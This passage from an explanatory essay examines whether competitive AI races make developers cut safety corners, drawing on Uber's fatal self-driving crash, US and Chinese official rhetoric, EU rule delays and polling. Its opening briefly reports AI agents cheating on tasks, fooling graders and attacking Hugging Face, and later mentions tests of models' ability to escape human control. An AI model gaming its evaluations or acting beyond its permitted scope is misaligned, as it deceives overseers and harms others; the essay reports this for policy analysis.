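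These results don't establish that falling behind makes developers careless. Google's two models in the table differ by almost 55 percentage points, which the company's place in the race can't explain. OpenAI's record also changed while it stayed near the front. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but its newest model had the lowest cheating rate in December. Also in July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

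Leading and trailing developers also differ in other ways that affect safety:

- **Money.** A company with more revenue can pay for both better models and more safety work. A poorer one may lag in both without ever choosing to cut corners.
- **Culture.** Anthropic's founders were worried about AI risk before the company led anything.
- **Customers.** Businesses that pay for agents to work unsupervised want agents that don't cheat. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so a weak model hurts it less, and it has little reason to think of itself as losing.

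Causation could also run the other way, from precautions to rank. A model that learns to fool its graders during training may learn less about the tasks themselves, so a developer that prevents cheating may end up with a better product and a higher rank. Twenty models from a handful of companies are too few to separate these explanations. A better test would follow a single company and check whether its precautions changed as its position did.

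### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber's self-driving programme offers some evidence of this kind. Uber started it in 2015, years after Google had started the project that became Waymo. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, believed that a rival with driverless taxis could put Uber out of business. In 2016 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who would soon run the programme, told Kalanick in a message that it was a race they needed to win. The message came out in a lawsuit between Waymo and Uber.

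Uber was still well behind in early 2018. The *New York Times* reported that its cars in Arizona were struggling to go 13 miles without a human driver stepping in, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600. Different roads and ways of counting could explain part of that gap, but not most of it. Even so, Uber hoped to start a driverless service by the end of the year.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and it couldn't recognise someone crossing the road as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was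 driving, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other.

The board said the probable cause was that the safety operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut from two operators per car to one. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager for the programme.

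The board's statement of the cause doesn't mention competition, although this looks like a laggard cutting corners to catch up. Uber was known for ignoring rules in its taxi business well before anyone could say it was losing the race to build driverless cars. Kalanick and Levandowski, who had talked most about winning, were no longer in charge, having left in 2017. Uber was also behind throughout the programme, so we can't tell from its record how it would have behaved in the lead.

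The evidence is clearer about what happened after the accident. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, even though this put it further behind. When it resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber therefore became more careful while it was still trailing, after learning from the accident how much carelessness could harm the company.

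Uber gave up building its own self-driving system in December 2020. Aurora, another developer, took over the unit, and Uber invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with about a quarter of the company. Being behind was only one reason to leave, since the pandemic had cut demand for rides and Uber was under pressure to stop losing money. Uber also still had a ride business that could profit from other companies' driverless cars, and in 2023 it began offering rides in Waymo's.

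## Governments that call the AI race lost, won or close

Uber's managers discussed winning in private messages, which became public only because of a lawsuit. People usually talk about the AI race between the United States and China in public, often while asking a government for something. These are some of the best-known claims about who has won or will win.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | What the speaker wanted |
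|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Chaillan, former software chief of the US Air Force | October 2021 | "It is already over in my opinion" | Faster reform of the US military |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia | November 5, 2025 | "China is going to win the AI race" | Fewer state AI laws and looser limits on chip exports |
| Justin Lin, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models | January 10, 2026 | The chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years is "below 20 percent" | Possibly access to better chips |
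| President Donald Trump | September 13, 2026 | The United States is ahead, and "whoever wins AI wins" | No slowdown |

### Estimates and pleas

A claim is more likely to be sincere if the speaker stands by it and has something to lose by making it. Chaillan did not stand by his claim that the race was "already over." On October 11, The Washington Times (2021) quoted him saying that the country had "not lost the war" but needed to wake up. In his later correction, reproduced by Overt Defense, he added that China was already leading in AI and cyber. He may sincerely have thought that the United States was behind and would lose unless it changed, but his claim that the race was over was a plea for that change.

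Chaillan's remark is hard to link to any policy. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had called for a fivefold increase months before Chaillan spoke.

Huang retreated within hours, saying in an Nvidia statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" (Quartz, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks*). In the original interview, he had complained that American states might produce 50 new regulations (Axios, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*). He also blamed export restrictions (Nolan, 2025, *Is China about to win the AI race?*). Both complaints suited a company that wants to sell more chips. Huang may still believe that China's energy supply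 and research talent give it an advantage, two reasons mentioned in *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025).

Within about five weeks of Huang's forecast, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His advisers had argued for months for more chip exports and fewer state rules, so the forecast probably had little influence on either decision.

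The Chinese developers' pessimism looks more sincere. Lin said at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit held by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu, that even 20% was "already very optimistic", according to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap might be widening. Executives at the summit said American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times the size of China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

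One analyst suspected the speakers of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). But Zhipu had sold shares to the public only days earlier, so saying that the company was falling behind risked alarming its new investors.

By October the best Chinese models were within about 3% of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record, according to the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This doesn't refute Lin, who was talking about overtaking the leaders. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts interviewed for Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) said this isn't the only explanation for their progress. A developer that trains on the leader's models may stay close behind without ever overtaking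 it.

Trump's claim to be ahead agrees with these measurements, so it is a fair estimate as well as an argument. He made it a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, in response to a reporter who asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

Few Americans share Trump's view of who is ahead. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were level, and 33% weren't sure (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in several US-allied countries also increasingly see China as the leader.

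### How opposite claims support the same American policy

American politicians have cited both the risk of losing the AI race and the country's lead in it as reasons to oppose regulation. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). In September 2026, Trump opposed a slowdown because the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it there. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said losing the country's edge would threaten national security.

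A leader should be able to take more care than a racer that is level, but enmity may explain why being ahead would count against precautions. Enmity is how much each side minds the other winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8 if enmity is 0.25, but only 0.2 if both sides regard second place as worthless. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies that second place is worth very little. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, reasoned similarly when he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

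Some of the policy came before the claim later used to justify it. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said afterwards that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

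Officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies on chips. The Biden administration restricted exports partly to stop China from reaching AGI first. Trump's advisers, some of whom doubt that AGI is near, say that America wins if the world runs on American technology, including American chips. Belief in a race can't by itself explain why these policies differ. A company's commercial interests often predict its position better than its belief in a race does. Nvidia sells chips and opposes the restrictions. Anthropic supports them, and it competes with the Chinese developers who would buy the chips. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also argues that China could overtake the United States militarily if it built powerful AI first.

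Companies have also used the threat of defeat to ask for public money and oppose regulation. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI. One official concluded it was just a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though mainly on other grounds.

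*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this kind of talk weakens rules at home and reduces international initiatives to unenforceable statements. But such talk doesn't always prevent regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although advertisements for the ban had warned that China would gain the advantage. The White House accord on AI safety came about two weeks after Trump's remarks in September 2026. It set no limit on speed, so Washington could support it without deliberately giving up any of its lead.

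### China adds rules without slowing down

Chinese developers face many of the pressures that might tempt a developer that is behind to cut corners. They have fewer chips and less money than their American rivals, and some of their leaders doubt they can catch up. For years they published little about safety. An analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 found that only 3.6%, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

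That began to change in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to test whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of its latest model, and Alibaba kept its most powerful one closed.

The Chinese government has also tightened its rules. Since September 2025 it has required companies to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks. In September 2026 officials published a new version of their AI safety framework, which explicitly covers loss of control. They have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

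These changes seem closer to the model of Stafford and colleagues, in which a laggard takes more care as it catches up, than to the behaviour of a laggard that has given up. The content labels came before the gloomy summit in January, and the companies became more open about safety while the gap was shrinking. Thorbecke suggests a simpler reason, which is that the Communist Party is obsessed with control and doesn't want autonomous machines to threaten it.

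None of these rules requires developers to slow down. Rapley (2026) writes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Beijing takes many AI risks seriously but thinks the United States should restrain its own systems if it fears losing control of them. AI that can improve itself without human direction doesn't yet seem imminent in China. If Beijing thinks that only American systems could cause a catastrophe, it has little reason to slow its own developers.

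Chinese researchers are producing evidence against that view. A Shanghai laboratory tested five leading open models and found early signs of the abilities a system would need to escape human control. Tang has said that managing self-improving AI will require international cooperation.

Cooperation has made little progress. Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as much as they can while keeping their lead over China. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

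### Why Europe postponed its rules

Many in the European Union see it as behind in the AI race, and in 2026 it postponed some of its main AI safety rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used to choose staff or assess borrowers, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

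Fear of falling behind helped build support for the delay. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China in advanced technology. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had already asked for a two-year delay.

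The Commission gave a more practical reason: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. It first proposed to start the duties once the standards and other guidance were ready, with the later dates as the deadline. A regulator with no interest in a race might have done the same. The US government and large technology companies were also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

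The EU delayed the high-risk duties, which apply mainly to companies that build or use AI for sensitive purposes. It did not postpone in the same way the separate rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. If the EU had been trying to catch up in the race to AGI, it would have had more reason to relax the rules for those developers. The delay makes more sense as an attempt to help European firms adopt AI, a race in which Europe still has a chance.

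### Countries that cannot win alone

Some middle powers have sided with the United States. G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A year later the American and Emirati governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. Japan, South Korea and Australia have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals.

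Other governments are pooling resources. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large shared computing centres where researchers and companies across Europe could train AI. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with other democracies on AI so that they wouldn't have to choose between the great powers and the biggest technology companies. Countries that pool resources can also side with a leader, since most European data centres still depend on American chips.

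Britain has moved from following the United States towards seeking rules for AI. In February 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI. It would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham plans to pursue the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

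Britain would give up little by signing such a compact because it has no frontier AI company of its own. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) The United States and China would have more to lose. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears falling further behind, according to University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). The article proposes narrower cooperation that wouldn't require either country to slow down, such as containing AI-enabled cyberattacks before they spread through other countries. Middle powers have a strong interest in this because the leaders' accidents can harm them even though they have no chance of winning the race.

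### Does race language change what people want?

There is little experimental evidence on whether race language weakens support for safety rules. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an American experiment in which some participants read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The message about staying ahead had little effect. Musk's warning led to a 27% drop in agreement that the country should invest more in military AI.

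All participants, including those who saw no further message, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered without reading about a race. The questions also covered military spending and cooperation with China, not safety rules at home.

An experiment in China comes closer to measuring whether people will give up a precaution. Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies (*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*). The reminders made people, especially men and those with a college education, more willing to share personal data with private companies. Nationalism seems to have made them more willing to give up some privacy, but this doesn't show that they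 would accept less testing of dangerous systems.

Polls suggest that most Americans want safety rules even after hearing the case against them. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59% to 69% of people found various arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation, but 79% still wanted AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a government test before use.

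Wording and sponsorship may affect such results. A poll by America's New Majority Project found that the threat of China leading in AI could weaken support for restrictions. A campaign group for artists, many of whom fear that AI will take their work, paid for a poll that found guardrails were more popular than beating China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

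Some people who worry about China want a treaty instead of fewer rules. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

If race language weakens American rules, it probably does so by influencing officials more than voters. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

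### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race was dangerous, whether or not a race was under way. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on their work to argue that both the race narrative and an actual race make technical precautions less likely. One government says it is racing, spends more and loosens its rules. Its rival takes this as a sign of hostile intent and speeds up. The first government then points to the rival's efforts as proof that it was right. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition" because it inspires actions that make it true.

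Rendall and colleagues report that Ó hÉigeartaigh, in later work, argues that people linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the companies racing towards AGI are American. China's main national plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and in its latest five-year plan the country says only that it will explore ways of developing general AI. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

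American claims to the contrary have sometimes rested on little evidence. In late 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of a US congressional commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's roughly 800-page report contained no evidence for this, according to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

Others reply that the rivalry is real even if parts of the story are wrong. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions whether there is a finish line that brings permanent advantage. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Even if China isn't racing now, the case for racing needs only a rival that is likely to race in the future, as *Against racing to AGI* points out in setting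 out the view it opposes.

Both sides can be right, since two countries can compete over chips, weapons and markets without both racing to AGI. For safety, it matters more whether China would match American restraint, and whether race talk makes that less likely. There is some evidence that it does. When the Trump administration published its action plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that its opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. But this is one person's account, and China still tightened its safety rules over the next year, though they might have been stronger without American race talk.

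The harm from race talk also depends on how much a government must trust its rival before it should hold back. Suppose hostile speeches cut a government's confidence in its rival's restraint from 60% to 40%. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the government needs only 11% confidence, so it should still hold back. But if racing alone were almost as good for it as mutual restraint, so that it needed 50% confidence, it should now race.
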